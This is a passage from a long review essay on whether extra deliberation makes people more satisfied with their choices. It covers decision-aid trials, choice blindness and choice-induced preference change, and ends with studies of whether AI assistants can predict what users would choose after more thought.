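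Which poster someone prefers is a matter of taste, but a game played for points comes closer to having a right answer. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Can anticipated regret promote rationality*, had people inflate balloons on a screen. Each pump added 10 points to a balloon's value, but if the balloon burst, its points were lost. Players could stop at any time and keep the points. Whatever the rule for when balloons burst, some number of pumps earns the most on average, but the players didn't know the rule.

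In their third randomised experiment, Liu and Liu had 161 adults play a game. They gave some players only three seconds for each decision and the others unlimited time. Before the game, some players recalled a decision they strongly regretted and imagined how they would feel if they took a risk and lost everything. The rest recalled something routine, such as a bus journey. The table shows how satisfied players were with their choices afterwards, out of seven.

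| | No time limit | Three seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled a routine activity | 3.83 | 4.50 |
| Imagined regret | 4.64 | 4.60 |

Players with the time limit were slightly more satisfied on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The limit is unlikely to have lowered satisfaction by more than about a tenth of a point.

This result is weak support for quick decisions. Three seconds may be enough to decide whether to pump a balloon once more, especially after dozens of pumps. Among players who had not imagined regret, those with the time limit also stopped sooner, after 5.7 pumps instead of 7.9 on the balloons that didn't burst. They probably burst fewer balloons, which could have pleased them regardless of how long they had to decide.

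Imagining regret raised satisfaction in all three of Liu and Liu's experiments. In the first, average satisfaction was 4.48 among people who imagined regret and 3.85 among those who didn't. Imagining regret is a kind of deliberation, so what people think about may matter more than how long they think. Liu and Liu conclude that it helps even under time pressure, but they found a benefit of only 0.10 points with a time limit, compared with 0.81 without one. That experiment had about 40 people in each group, too few to establish whether the difference was real.

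### Better-informed patients with the same regrets

Patients face choices with much larger consequences, and medical researchers have run far more randomised trials than psychologists have. In 2024, Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, published its latest review of decision aids, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*. It covers 209 trials with 107,698 adults and 71 decisions, such as whether to have a joint replaced or be screened for prostate cancer. The trials compared an aid with usual care, which often included general information.

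| Outcome | Effect of the aid | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Choice fits the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |
| Regret, out of 100 | 1.2 points lower (from 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) | 22 | High |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The difference in regret was too small to distinguish from no difference, but one would expect less regret if the aids led many more patients to a choice that fitted what they cared about.

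The average may again hide a benefit to some patients. Suppose 30 in 100 patients would make a fitting choice with usual care, and the aid would raise that to about 52. If only those 22 additional patients regretted their choice less, an average drop in regret of 1.2 points across all 100 would mean a drop of about 5 points for each of the 22. An average drop of 3 points, which the trials can't quite rule out, would mean a drop of nearly 14. Both figures are guesses, because regret and fit were measured in different trials.

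The better fit may also be a poor guide to how patients will feel later. A patient who has just ticked "avoiding surgery" in an aid's values exercise has a reason to choose the tablets. If she formed that preference while filling in the form, her choice would match her answers without suiting her any better. And much of what people regret about a treatment is how it turned out, which an aid can't control.

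Cochrane lists regret among the possible harms of decision aids. The high-certainty evidence from the trials is therefore most useful for reassuring doctors who worry that telling patients more will make them regret their choices later.

*Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 30 randomised trials of decision aids with 4,303 cancer patients. The aids improved knowledge and left patients less torn, but across nine trials the average gain in satisfaction was only 0.03 standard deviations. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.48, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that aids don't effectively increase satisfaction is too strong. The trials also used six different questionnaires, some about the decision and others about the information or care that patients received.

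Decision aids may help some patients more than others. *Effectiveness of decision aids for female BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation carriers* reviews trials among women whose genes put them at high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In one trial, women who used an aid scored 31.2 for satisfaction with their decision, compared with 26.2 for those who didn't. In another, the aid increased satisfaction among women who were undecided when the trial began. It also made these women feel less torn, but had no clear effect on how torn women felt if they had already decided. If this holds more widely, a trial that enrols many people who have already decided will underestimate how much an aid helps those who haven't.

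### Higher pay and lower satisfaction

The evidence about careers seems at first to point the other way. *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) reported on 548 students from 11 American colleges who were looking for their first job after graduating. The researchers measured how far each student tended to "maximise" (look for the best option) or "satisfice" (stop at one that is good enough), then followed the students from November to May.

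Maximisers, who look for the best option, accepted jobs with an average starting salary of $44,515, compared with $37,085 for satisficers, who settle for one that is good enough. Yet maximisers were less satisfied with their offers, rating their satisfaction at 7.02 out of 9, compared with 7.58 for satisficers. The main analyses of pay and satisfaction included only about 125 students, but the link between maximising and lower satisfaction was unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained when the researchers compared students with similar pay.

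This study is correlational. Nobody assigned students to search more or less, so we can't tell whether searching made the maximisers dissatisfied or whether people who are hard to please also search more. Several details favour the second explanation:

- Maximisers already felt worse in November, when they were just beginning to search. On a nine-point scale of negative feelings such as stress and pessimism, they averaged 5.54 and satisficers 4.81. By May the gap had narrowed slightly, from 0.73 to 0.59 points. If months of searching had made maximisers unhappy, it should have grown.
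- One item on the questionnaire that identified maximisers was "I have a hard time finding clothes that I really love". Someone who agrees with that is telling the researchers that she is seldom satisfied, so it is no surprise if she is also less satisfied with a job offer.
- Maximisers did not have reliably more interviews or offers. At the highest-ranked universities, the typical maximiser and the typical satisficer both planned to apply for 30 jobs.

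Iyengar and colleagues considered whether maximisers are simply less happy people. They answered that students who fantasised more often about jobs they weren't pursuing tended to be less satisfied, as did those who wished more strongly that they had pursued more options, even after allowing for how students felt in November. But a student who dislikes the offer she has accepted will naturally think about other jobs, so her fantasies could result from her dissatisfaction rather than cause it.

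The students were also judging jobs they had not started. A maximiser might have come to love the work, or the extra $7,430 a year might have mattered more to her once she had rent to pay.

Later research has confirmed the correlation without explaining it. In *The wellbeing implications of maximizing*, Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2022) combined 108 papers covering 47,245 people and found that maximisers report lower wellbeing, though less so when their attention is on the process of choosing rather than the outcome. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't rule out that maximisers are simply harder to please. Researchers could test this by paying randomly chosen students to apply for 10 extra jobs, then asking both them and the other students a year later how they liked their work.

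Satisfaction may also depend on how students remember their deliberation. *Positive Illusions* (2005) followed job-seeking students through two studies that each lasted a year. Those who overestimated how consistent their preferences had been were more satisfied with the result. This is also a correlation, and confident people might both overlook their changes of mind and like their jobs more. But people who notice how much their preferences shifted during a search may be less sure that they chose the right job.

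### People who let a coin decide

In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) randomly nudged major life decisions. He set up a website for people who couldn't decide whether to quit a job, end a relationship or make some other change, and used a simulated coin toss to tell each of them either to make the change or to leave things as they were for at least two months. He surveyed them two and six months later, along with friends or relatives whom about 30 per cent of them had named beforehand. The study includes 22,511 tosses.

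Most people did not let the coin decide for them. After two months, 56 per cent had followed the coin on decisions that outside raters considered important, compared with the 50 per cent expected if everyone had ignored it. A toss that came up "change" made people about 11 percentage points more likely to change. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore mostly involve people whom the coin had not influenced.

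Levitt corrects for this by dividing the difference in happiness between the groups by the difference in how many people made the change. At six months, his results for important decisions imply a gap in happiness of about 0.24 on a ten-point scale, so the calculation is roughly

$$\frac{\text{difference in happiness}}{\text{difference in share who changed}}=\frac{0.24}{0.112}\approx 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

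This is the estimated gain in happiness from the change among people who made it only because of the coin toss. The margin of error runs from about 0.9 to 3.4 points. For less important decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, making the change had no clear effect on happiness.

People also approved of the changes, even before they were reliably happier. Two months after the coin toss, Levitt asked whether they had made the correct decision, scoring yes as 1, no as 0 and anything else as 0.5. Making an important change because of the coin raised this score by 0.46 and the score for whether they would decide the same way again by 0.29.

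The correction works only if the coin affected happiness solely through what people did. Because so few people followed the coin, even a small violation of this condition would change the estimate a lot. Suppose that an instruction to stay in a bad job left people 0.1 points less happy, whether or not they obeyed. The calculation would turn that into an apparent benefit of 0.9 points from quitting. The estimate for quitting a job, 5.2 points out of 10, is too large to believe and has a very wide margin of error.

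People who followed the coin were also more likely to answer the surveys. In the working-paper version, *Heads or Tails* (2016), Levitt used the friends' reports to find that about 86 per cent of them completed the two-month survey, against 80 per cent of those who hadn't followed it. This difference makes the coin look more influential than it was and could bias the happiness estimate in either direction. Many participants were also fans of Levitt's books and podcast, and few other people would toss a coin to make a decision about marriage.

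Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. The study doesn't show that they think too much, because everyone in it tossed the coin and no group went on deliberating. But the result does suggest a drawback of deliberation that laboratory experiments miss. Someone still deciding whether to leave her job stays in it in the meantime, so if people who are stuck would usually be happier leaving, another month of thought delays the improvement by a month.

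The finding is hard to apply to the teacher. Levitt left out choices between two new options, such as which house to buy, because neither option keeps things as they are. Among people asking "Should I move?", the coin toss had almost no effect on whether they had moved two months later.

### Keeping the other option open

People can keep deliberating after a choice if they are still free to reverse it. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested how this freedom affects satisfaction by teaching a photography course at Harvard. Students took pictures that were meaningful to them, printed two in a darkroom, and then had to give one up. Some students, chosen at random, were told that they could swap the prints during the next few days, and the others were told that their decision was final.

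The students who could swap prints liked the one they had kept less than the other students liked theirs. A separate group of students, who only predicted how they would feel, expected that being able to swap would make no difference. Gilbert and Ebert repeated the comparison with art posters. When they described that experiment to another group, most people said they would rather be able to change their minds.

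They attribute this to people making the best of what they can't change. The owner of a tiny sports car comes to enjoy its size, while someone who can still return it keeps wondering whether it is too cramped. On this account, people who can still reverse a choice keep deliberating and spend that time looking for faults.

The photography experiment involved just 64 students, some of whom only made predictions, and there appears to be no published direct replication. However, other researchers have found the same effect, and *Reversible decisions* (2013) describes three further studies of why it occurs. One of the researchers behind several such studies writes in Leiden Psychology Blog's *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy* that being able to reverse a choice draws people's attention to the aspects of it that make them less satisfied.

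This is not evidence against thinking for a week before choosing. Before the photography students picked a print, the researchers told them whether they could swap it later, and invited those whose choice was final to take their time. Those students may therefore have thought harder, which could partly explain why they liked their prints more. The teacher could take her week and then sign a lease with no break clause. She might be happier in the flat as a result, but she would be stuck with it if she found hidden damp in the first month. The students, by contrast, had made their prints themselves and had little left to discover about them. When an option may have a serious hidden fault, being able to reverse the choice can be worth being somewhat less content with it.

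The difficulty of reversing a change might also explain part of Levitt's result. Someone who quits a job or ends a relationship usually can't go back, but someone who stays can still leave later. If people come to accept what they can't undo, those who made a change would end up happier than those who didn't, even if leaving was no better for them than staying.

### How the kind of choice matters

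Thinking carefully helped least when the choice was a matter of taste. The students could see everything about the posters in a minute, and a poster that comes to mind unprompted is probably one the person likes. Patients had much more to learn about their options, and learning it changed what they chose. But a patient who has surgery never finds out how she would have felt on the tablets, so she may feel just as much regret even if she made a much better decision.

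Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to think or search for longer before taking a job and then asked how much they liked it. Levitt used a coin toss to randomise what people did, and Iyengar and colleagues only measured how people searched, so neither study isolates the effect of deliberating.

Deliberation should increase later satisfaction most when a choice has a right answer, because thinking can correct an error and the person can later discover that it did. Researchers have found that training on biases or written justification improves people's answers to puzzles, but they measured only the answers. In the balloon game, players rated their satisfaction without being told how many pumps would have been best. Researchers could fill both gaps with an experiment on electricity tariffs, giving half the customers a worked comparison and a day to study it. After a year, they could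 ask all the customers how satisfied they were, show them what each tariff would have cost, and ask again. If the customers who had studied the comparison were more satisfied than the others only the second time, the first ratings would have missed a real benefit.

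## What later approval measures

A customer who sees what every tariff would have cost her can compare her choice with the alternatives. People rarely have this kind of information, so they may approve of a choice for reasons other than how it compares. A teacher who took a week to choose a quiet flat may like it a year later mainly because she chose it, or she may be pleased that she spent so long deciding.

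### Liking something because you chose it

Psychologists have studied choice-induced preference change since 1956 using the free-choice experiment. In a typical version, a student ranks fifteen art prints, chooses between the ones she ranked seventh and ninth, and then ranks all fifteen again. The print she chose usually moves up and the one she rejected usually moves down. Researchers add the two movements together and call the total the spread. For half a century they took a positive spread as evidence that choosing had changed people's tastes. The usual explanation was that people feel uncomfortable rejecting something with good points, and feel better if they come to think less of it.

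In 2010, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that a spread would appear even if nobody's tastes changed. A ranking is an imperfect measure of what someone likes, and her choice provides more information about it. Suppose ten students all rank print A two places above print B. Six of them really prefer A, by four places, and choose it. The other four really prefer B, by one place, and choose that. If the second ranking is accurate, A moves two places further ahead for the six who chose it. For the four who chose B, that print goes from two places behind to one place ahead, a movement of three. The average spread is

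$$\frac{6\times 2+4\times 3}{10}=2.4 \text{ places},$$

although no student has changed her mind about anything.

To find out how much of the usual result came from this, Chen and Risen had some students choose after the first ranking and others choose only after the second. A choice made at the end can't affect rankings already given. The table shows the average spread, measured in ranking places.

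| | Chose between the rankings | Chose after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

Most of the spread in the first experiment, and about half of it in the second, appeared without any influence from the choice. The rest of the spread in the second experiment was suggestive, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100. Students in the second experiment may have had more reason to make the best of their choice, because they expected to receive the print they chose, whereas those in the first had only a small chance of getting it.

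Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, that the theorem behind the objection is wrong as Chen and Risen stated it, though part of it can be saved. The objection to the older experiments still stands, because the students who chose last also produced a spread, and that result doesn't depend on the theorem.

Researchers responded by designing experiments that avoid the problem. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 such experiments with 2,191 participants in total. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.32 to 0.49, and no sign that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. The difference in Chen and Risen's second experiment is similar, at about 0.38.

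One design prevents people's original preferences from guiding their choice. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, people rated holiday destinations and then made a "blind" choice between two of them. They believed that the names had flashed up too quickly to read, but the screen had shown only meaningless words, as Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) explain in *Preference Change through Choice*. Afterwards, people rated the destination they thought they had picked higher than before, but they did not rate the other one lower.

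The effect may also last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which, three years later, people still gave higher ratings to destinations they had chosen. This happened only when they had made the choice themselves, not when a computer had told them what to choose. That comparison alone can't answer Chen and Risen's objection, because a person's own choice gives information about her tastes and a computer's instruction doesn't. But if the effect lasts for years, waiting a year before asking the teacher about her flat won't remove it.

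Choosing an option doesn't always make people more likely to prefer it later. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested this with lotteries that paid real money. People first chose between a target lottery, such as a 32 per cent chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50, and an alternative that was clearly worse or better. The researchers selected the alternative at random to control whether people took or rejected the target. Everyone then chose between the target and a new lottery. Over eight such choices, people who had earlier taken the targets picked them 6.05 times on average, and people who had rejected them 6.02 times. The analysis covered 586 people, so it should have detected even a fairly small effect.

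However, nobody gave up anything attractive in those first choices. Alós-Ferrer and Granic treat choices with real trade-offs as a separate question, and most of the 43 earlier experiments studied choices of that kind. The teacher also faced a trade-off. She gave up light and a central location, so she has a reason to decide that they didn't matter much. If she had signed for the bright flat, she would have had just as much reason to decide that the noise didn't matter much.

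### Defending a choice you never made

If people approve of their choices because the choices suit them, they should object when somebody hands them the wrong thing. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested this with a card trick. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed the person the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

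People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Counting suspicions voiced later, the researchers put the total at no more than 26 per cent. The rest of the time, people explained a choice they hadn't made with as much confidence and detail as their real ones. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the photo in their hand, such as liking the earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none. The researchers called this choice blindness.

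The experiment also varied how long people could look at each pair: two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked. Having more time didn't change which faces people preferred, but those with unlimited time noticed more of the swaps. Deliberation may therefore make people more aware of what they chose even when it doesn't change the choice. But even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, people missed almost three-quarters of the swaps.

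*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) reports a later experiment in which 40 people chose between the same pairs of faces twice. After some of the first choices, the experimenter swapped the faces and presented the rejected one as the person's choice. When there had been no swap, people chose the same face again 93 per cent of the time. After a swap, they returned to their original choice only 57 per cent of the time, and only 44 per cent of the time if they hadn't noticed it. When they rated each face separately at the end, they also gave the rejected faces higher scores if the experimenter had presented them as choices (5.2 out of 10, against 4.6).

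The 2011 review by Johansson and colleagues describes similar results for choices about jam, tea, gambles and politics, some of which matter more to people than faces in an experiment. In the study of gambles, people reviewed their earlier choices between imaginary sums of money after researchers had secretly reversed some of them. They were as satisfied with the reversed choices as with their own. Before the 2010 Swedish election, researchers used sleight of hand to reverse people's answers to questions about tax and other campaign issues, then asked them to explain their positions. People noticed only about a fifth of the changes, and 10 per cent moved from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other.

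People who rate AI systems have the same difficulty. Developers train these systems partly on judgements about which of two answers is better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people make such judgements and sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to report 91 per cent of 200 swaps. One chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped answer, which treated Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". If an assistant wrongly recorded that the teacher had preferred the quiet flat, she might explain that preference just as convincingly.

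### Did people really fail to notice?

Perhaps people notice more swaps than they mention. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports an experiment in which 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which eight times then showed them the one they had not chosen. They objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the swaps and showed them all the pairs, they identified 84 per cent of the swaps, including most of those they had not objected to. They rarely reported a swap where there had been none.

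Ten of the 41 had never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for choosing a picture they hadn't chosen. Some of the others thought they had pressed the wrong key.

The later answers might exaggerate how much people had noticed. Someone who remembers describing a picture of a lake could look at the pair, decide that she would have chosen the mountain, and conclude that there must have been a swap. In three experiments with 500 people, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues did find that people's memories of their past decisions partly reflected what they would decide now. But the experimenters in the 2025 study also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not people mentioned them, which hindsight can't explain.

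The 2025 experiment gave people five seconds to look at each picture before they had to explain it, and it involved more swaps than the original, so we can't tell from it how many people noticed the card trick. But it does make it less likely that people are generally blind to their own choices. Some people were probably being polite, or didn't care which picture they got.

Endorsement is hardly easier to measure if the students noticed the swapped pictures and kept quiet out of politeness. A patient who tells a researcher that she is happy with her treatment may also be going along with what seems to be expected. Her reasons can be fluent and specific without having anything to do with why she chose it. Politeness also doesn't obviously explain why people later picked the other face, unless they had been nearly indifferent to begin with.

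### Approving of how you decided

People also judge a choice by how they made it. Many believe quick choices are bad, so feeling hurried may itself cause regret.

Inbar, Botti and Hanko (2011), in *Decision speed and choice regret*, set out to separate the feeling of being hurried from the time actually spent. They gave 166 students exactly two minutes to choose a film on DVD from either 15 or 45 options. The students' headphones played a metronome that ticked either 40 or 80 times a minute. The table shows their average regret on a scale from 1 to 7.

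| | Slow metronome | Fast metronome |
|---|---|---|
| 15 films | 1.79 | 1.52 |
| 45 films | 1.52 | 2.23 |

Among students choosing from 45 films, those who heard the fast metronome felt more rushed and regretted their choice more, although everyone had two minutes. The researchers found no sign that the metronome affected which films people chose, so the extra regret seems to have come from feeling rushed.

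For this result, Inbar and colleagues left out ten students with extreme regret scores. With those students included, the averages followed the same pattern, but the combined effect of the metronome and the number of films was no longer statistically significant. All ten had heard either the fast metronome with 15 films or the slow one with 45. Most scores were close to the bottom of the scale, so the extreme ones must have been high. Leaving them out therefore lowered average regret in both groups, where the researchers expected little of it, and made the predicted pattern clearer.

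The other experiments in the paper are smaller still. In a pilot study with about 40 people, those choosing one chocolate from 30 regretted their choice much less if the experimenter told them to take their time and left the room than if the experimenter stayed (1.45 against 3.10). But the people left alone also spent longer choosing, so they may have found a nicer chocolate.

In the last experiment, 69 students had ten seconds to choose a chocolate after reading either that quick choices tend to be good or that they tend to be bad. Among those choosing from 24 chocolates, students who had read that quick choices are good felt less regret (2.84, against 3.72). Inbar and colleagues take this as evidence that believing quick choices are bad causes regret. But among those choosing from six chocolates, students who had read that quick choices are good felt more regret (3.06, against 1.82). Praising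 quick choices therefore didn't reduce regret overall, and the researchers' account doesn't explain why regret was higher after the praise when the selection was small.

We can't tell from these experiments how much feeling hurried matters when people choose a flat or decide about an operation. But they suggest that later approval is biased in favour of deliberation, because taking longer would reduce regret even when it didn't change the choice. That makes it more surprising that, in most randomised studies, people who deliberated longer were no more satisfied than the others.

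### Regretting a change of mind

*The revision bias* (Garcia-Rada, John and colleagues, 2019) describes a tendency to think something is better merely because somebody has revised it. This could help explain why people approve of the lottery choices they revise in the laboratory.

Once people know how things turned out, they can be biased against a revision instead. Most people believe they should stick with their first answer on a multiple-choice test. *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005) points out that nearly all the research contradicts this belief, since most changes are from a wrong answer to a right one and students who change answers usually gain marks. According to the paper, people blame themselves more for abandoning a right answer than for keeping a wrong one, so they remember their bad switches better and conclude that switching is a mistake.

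A measure of regret can then favour the worse policy. Suppose a student has doubts about ten answers, and switching would be right for six of them and wrong for four. Suppose also that a wrong switch causes her three units of regret and wrongly staying put causes one. If she always switches, she gets six answers right and suffers

$$4\times 3=12$$

units of regret. If she never switches, she gets only four right but suffers just 6 units. Someone who looked only at her regret would advise her to trust her first instinct.

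The same could happen to the teacher. If the quiet flat turns out to be damp, she will remember that she nearly signed for the bright one. If she had taken the bright flat at once and found it noisy, she might have blamed herself less, because she would never have come close to choosing the better one. Researchers may therefore overestimate how good a revision was if they ask people how they feel straight afterwards, and underestimate it if they ask after some outcomes have gone badly.

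### Disagreement about which self counts

Some people approve of a choice because it feels like their own, but they disagree about which way of deciding produces that feeling. In 2019, Sam Maglio and Taly Reich reported that people who chose based on their feelings saw the choice as a better reflection of their true self than people who deliberated did, and were more certain of their attitudes toward what they had chosen. On this evidence, the teacher might feel that the bright flat was "really her" while agreeing that the quiet one was the sensible decision.

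Kerem Oktar and Tania Lombrozo found in 2022 that people thought intuition more appropriate for some kinds of choice and deliberation for others, and saw those who chose intuitively as more authentic. When the researchers made authenticity more important, people gave intuition a larger role. So a person can think that deliberation leads to more accurate decisions and still not want to use it for a choice meant to express who she is.

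Others feel most like themselves when they follow reason. In work also published in 2019, Michail Kokkoris, Erik Hoelzl and Carlos Alós-Ferrer studied people who faced a temptation. Those who believed that reason should guide their decisions tended to be more satisfied when they resisted. This was less true of people who trusted their feelings more, because resisting could feel to them like betraying who they were. Two people could therefore turn down the same slice of cake after the same amount of thought but differ in how satisfied they were with the choice.

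In 2025, a team led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann published a comparison of how people in twelve very different countries prefer to make decisions. People generally preferred to rely on their own intuition or private deliberation rather than follow the advice of friends or the view of a crowd. This is a reason for an assistant to be careful about deciding for people, but the assistant can't infer from these results whether a particular user would rather stand by her first choice or her considered one.

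These findings are about what people believe. Neither belief makes a choice suit someone better, but both affect the answers researchers get. Patients who fill in the regret questionnaire used in medicine say whether their decision was "wise", a word that probably favours deliberation. If they were asked instead whether it was true to themselves, some might favour their first choice. When researchers ask only one of these questions, their choice of question partly determines the result.

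### When approval is good evidence

Later approval is most informative when researchers randomly assign people to deliberate more or less and then compare the two groups. If choosing an apartment makes everyone rate it one point higher, both groups' ratings rise equally and the difference between them stays the same.

Random assignment doesn't remove a bias that affects only one group. People who had a week will feel less rushed than people who had an hour, and more of them will have changed their minds. Researchers could instead give everyone a week, record both their first choice and their considered choice, and draw lots to decide which one they receive when the two differ. This would be easy with posters. If the people who got their considered choice were happier a month later, deliberation time could not explain the difference, because everyone would have deliberated equally. Some people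 who got their first choice would be disappointed at losing the draw, but that should matter less once they had lived with their poster for a while.

Researchers should record the first choice when people make it, because people's memories of it are unreliable. Sawa and colleagues found that people selectively forget their unsuccessful guesses within minutes, without realising it. A tenant who is asked a year later which flat she first wanted may sincerely name the one she lives in, even if she first preferred another.

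Whether the person has experienced the result also matters. In the face experiments, people defended their supposed choices within seconds, before they had learned anything that could have changed their minds. The students who had given reasons for their poster choices turned out to be less satisfied only when Wilson's group phoned them, after they had lived with the posters for weeks. Likewise, by living in the quiet flat, the teacher can discover that it is cold or that she misses the light, which she could not have learned from a week of thought or from explaining her choice well.

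Finally, approval means more if the person could easily have withheld it. The silent participants in the 2025 experiment had noticed that the picture was wrong but assumed they were supposed to play along. To get an honest answer, a researcher has to make clear that "I chose badly" is acceptable. Offering a real exchange is better still, but the offer should come as a surprise, because people who know from the start that they can swap tend to like what they have less. If the teacher's landlord owned both flats and offered after a year to move her to the bright one for free, her refusal would be much better evidence than her telling a friend she was glad.

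A person's refusal to give up a considered choice has to be compared with how often people keep a choice they only believe they considered. When researchers secretly swapped the face people had chosen for the one they had rejected, those who missed the swap usually picked the rejected face when they chose again. A person can therefore keep choosing something only because she believes she chose it before. Researchers could measure this effect by giving some people the choice they made before deliberating and telling them it was the one they made afterwards. If 80 per cent of people kept their real considered choice and 70 per cent kept the false one, only the difference of 10 percentage points would reflect what deliberation had led them to prefer. This deception would be unethical with a lease, but it would be easy to carry out with posters or films.

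## Whether assistants can tell what people would choose after more thought

To act on what the teacher would choose after more thought, an assistant has to predict that choice before she makes it. No published study appears to have tested whether AI systems can do this for real decisions. In related work, researchers have measured how well these systems predict ordinary choices, and have asked people what they think of an assistant's help some time after receiving it.

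### What people want from an assistant

In 2023, *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target* reported a survey of 1,000 Americans on how to instruct three imaginary AI systems: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. Participants rated five instructions, one of which was for the AI to do what it believed its users would do "if they had a very long time to think about it". Like Yudkowsky's proposal, this instruction relies on extrapolated preferences, but those of the users rather than of humanity.

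People most liked the instruction to consider many outcomes and take the action with the best result for society. Doing what users would do after long thought came next, about level with asking a wide range of people what they prefer. Following users' own values came fourth, and doing whatever the company wanted came last. But following users' values scored well except when the question was about government policy, so the overall ranking may understate how much people want a personal assistant to follow their values.

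The survey described the AI as smarter than the smartest people and very good at understanding them, so participants had little reason to worry that its prediction might be wrong. In earlier surveys by the same researchers, people expected that thinking for a long time would lead to the views they already held. If participants in this survey expected the same, they weren't agreeing to let an AI overrule them. A harder test would be to ask participants whether an assistant should act on a prediction that they will come to reject something they now believe.

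*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 140,834 messages that 52 people in the United States had sent to chatbots since December 2022. Among personal questions, the share asking the chatbot to make a decision rose over time, while the share asking it to set out options fell. Few participants had noticed this change. Asking for a decision was the most common kind of personal request in their messages, but they estimated that it ranked fourth.

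One of them explained, "I doubt myself a LOT." Another said they hand decisions to AI when they are stressed or facing something big, and prefer to work things out themselves when life is calmer. If that is common, people delegate most when a mistake would have the worst consequences for them.

People also seem to ask for a verdict more often when they believe they are talking to an AI. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 520 people discussed a personal decision with a chatbot, but some thought they were talking to another participant. Those who knew it was an AI asked for a verdict in 20 per cent of their messages, compared with 11 per cent for the others. The chatbot imitated a person when talking to the second group, so its style may explain part of the difference.

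Cheng and colleagues asked the 52 message donors how they would like an AI to answer personal questions. Of these, 24 wanted an equal balance between being told what to do and being helped to reach their own conclusion, 22 leaned toward help, and 6 leaned toward being told. Help may have sounded more attractive because they had just seen a report on how often they asked to be told, and one felt "a little gross" about it. In a separate test with 200 people, most said they liked replies that gave a verdict better at that moment, but they preferred the less directive replies when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation.

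So when someone asks for a verdict, an assistant can't easily infer that they want nothing else. Commercial models often make that inference anyway. Cheng and colleagues gave three of them personal questions that had originally received a verdict, and had them guess what the user wanted before answering. In 49 to 58 per cent of cases, the models guessed that the user wanted a fast answer.

### Predicting today's choices

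An assistant could try to use a person's instructions or past choices to learn what they want. To compare the two, Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants then made 13 new choices, and the researchers checked how many the agent predicted correctly.

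| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Their written instructions | 71% |
| Their 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Two well-selected earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions. Instructions that an AI wrote from the same 13 choices did almost as well as the choices themselves (73 per cent), so people seem to have had trouble describing what they wanted. The teacher's assistant might likewise learn more from the flats she has rented than from her description of a good one.

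Still, knowing a person's choices raised the agent's accuracy by only 9 percentage points over what it could guess about anybody. It predicted 99 per cent of the easy choices, where one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average, but only 69 per cent of the hard ones. When one of the two agents predicted a participant's choices better, the participant picked that agent 56 per cent of the time, which is not reliably better than chance.

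Ellis and Huang gave agents a person's instructions and past choices. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions in 67 per cent of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49 per cent. A user's choice of assistant may therefore partly determine whether her instructions or her past choices count for more.

Even a perfect score in this experiment would not show that an agent could predict what people would choose after more thought, because a prediction counted as correct if it matched what people chose in the same half-hour session. Six of the 13 questions resembled the pair of gambles on which Savage corrected himself. An agent that had learned Savage's habits could have predicted both of his original choices and received full marks, but one of those predictions would have been wrong after he reconsidered. An agent that accurately copies people's present choices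 also copies any they would take back. Ellis and Huang acknowledge the related problem that when people say one thing and do another, it may be unclear which represents their true preferences.

A direct test would have an assistant secretly forecast what people will choose after a week's thought, then compare its forecasts with their actual choices. The overall share of correct forecasts could be misleading, however. Suppose again that 20 out of 100 people change their minds. Always predicting the first choice would be right 80 times. An assistant that correctly identifies 12 of the 20, but also expects 10 of the other 80 to change, would be right slightly more often, 82 times. But if it acted on its forecasts, it would override the first choices of 22 people, 10 of whom would have kept those choices after a week's thought.

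### Recommending what people would ideally want

A system can also avoid relying on people's immediate choices without having to predict what they would choose after long reflection. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train models that could predict both preferences for new people.

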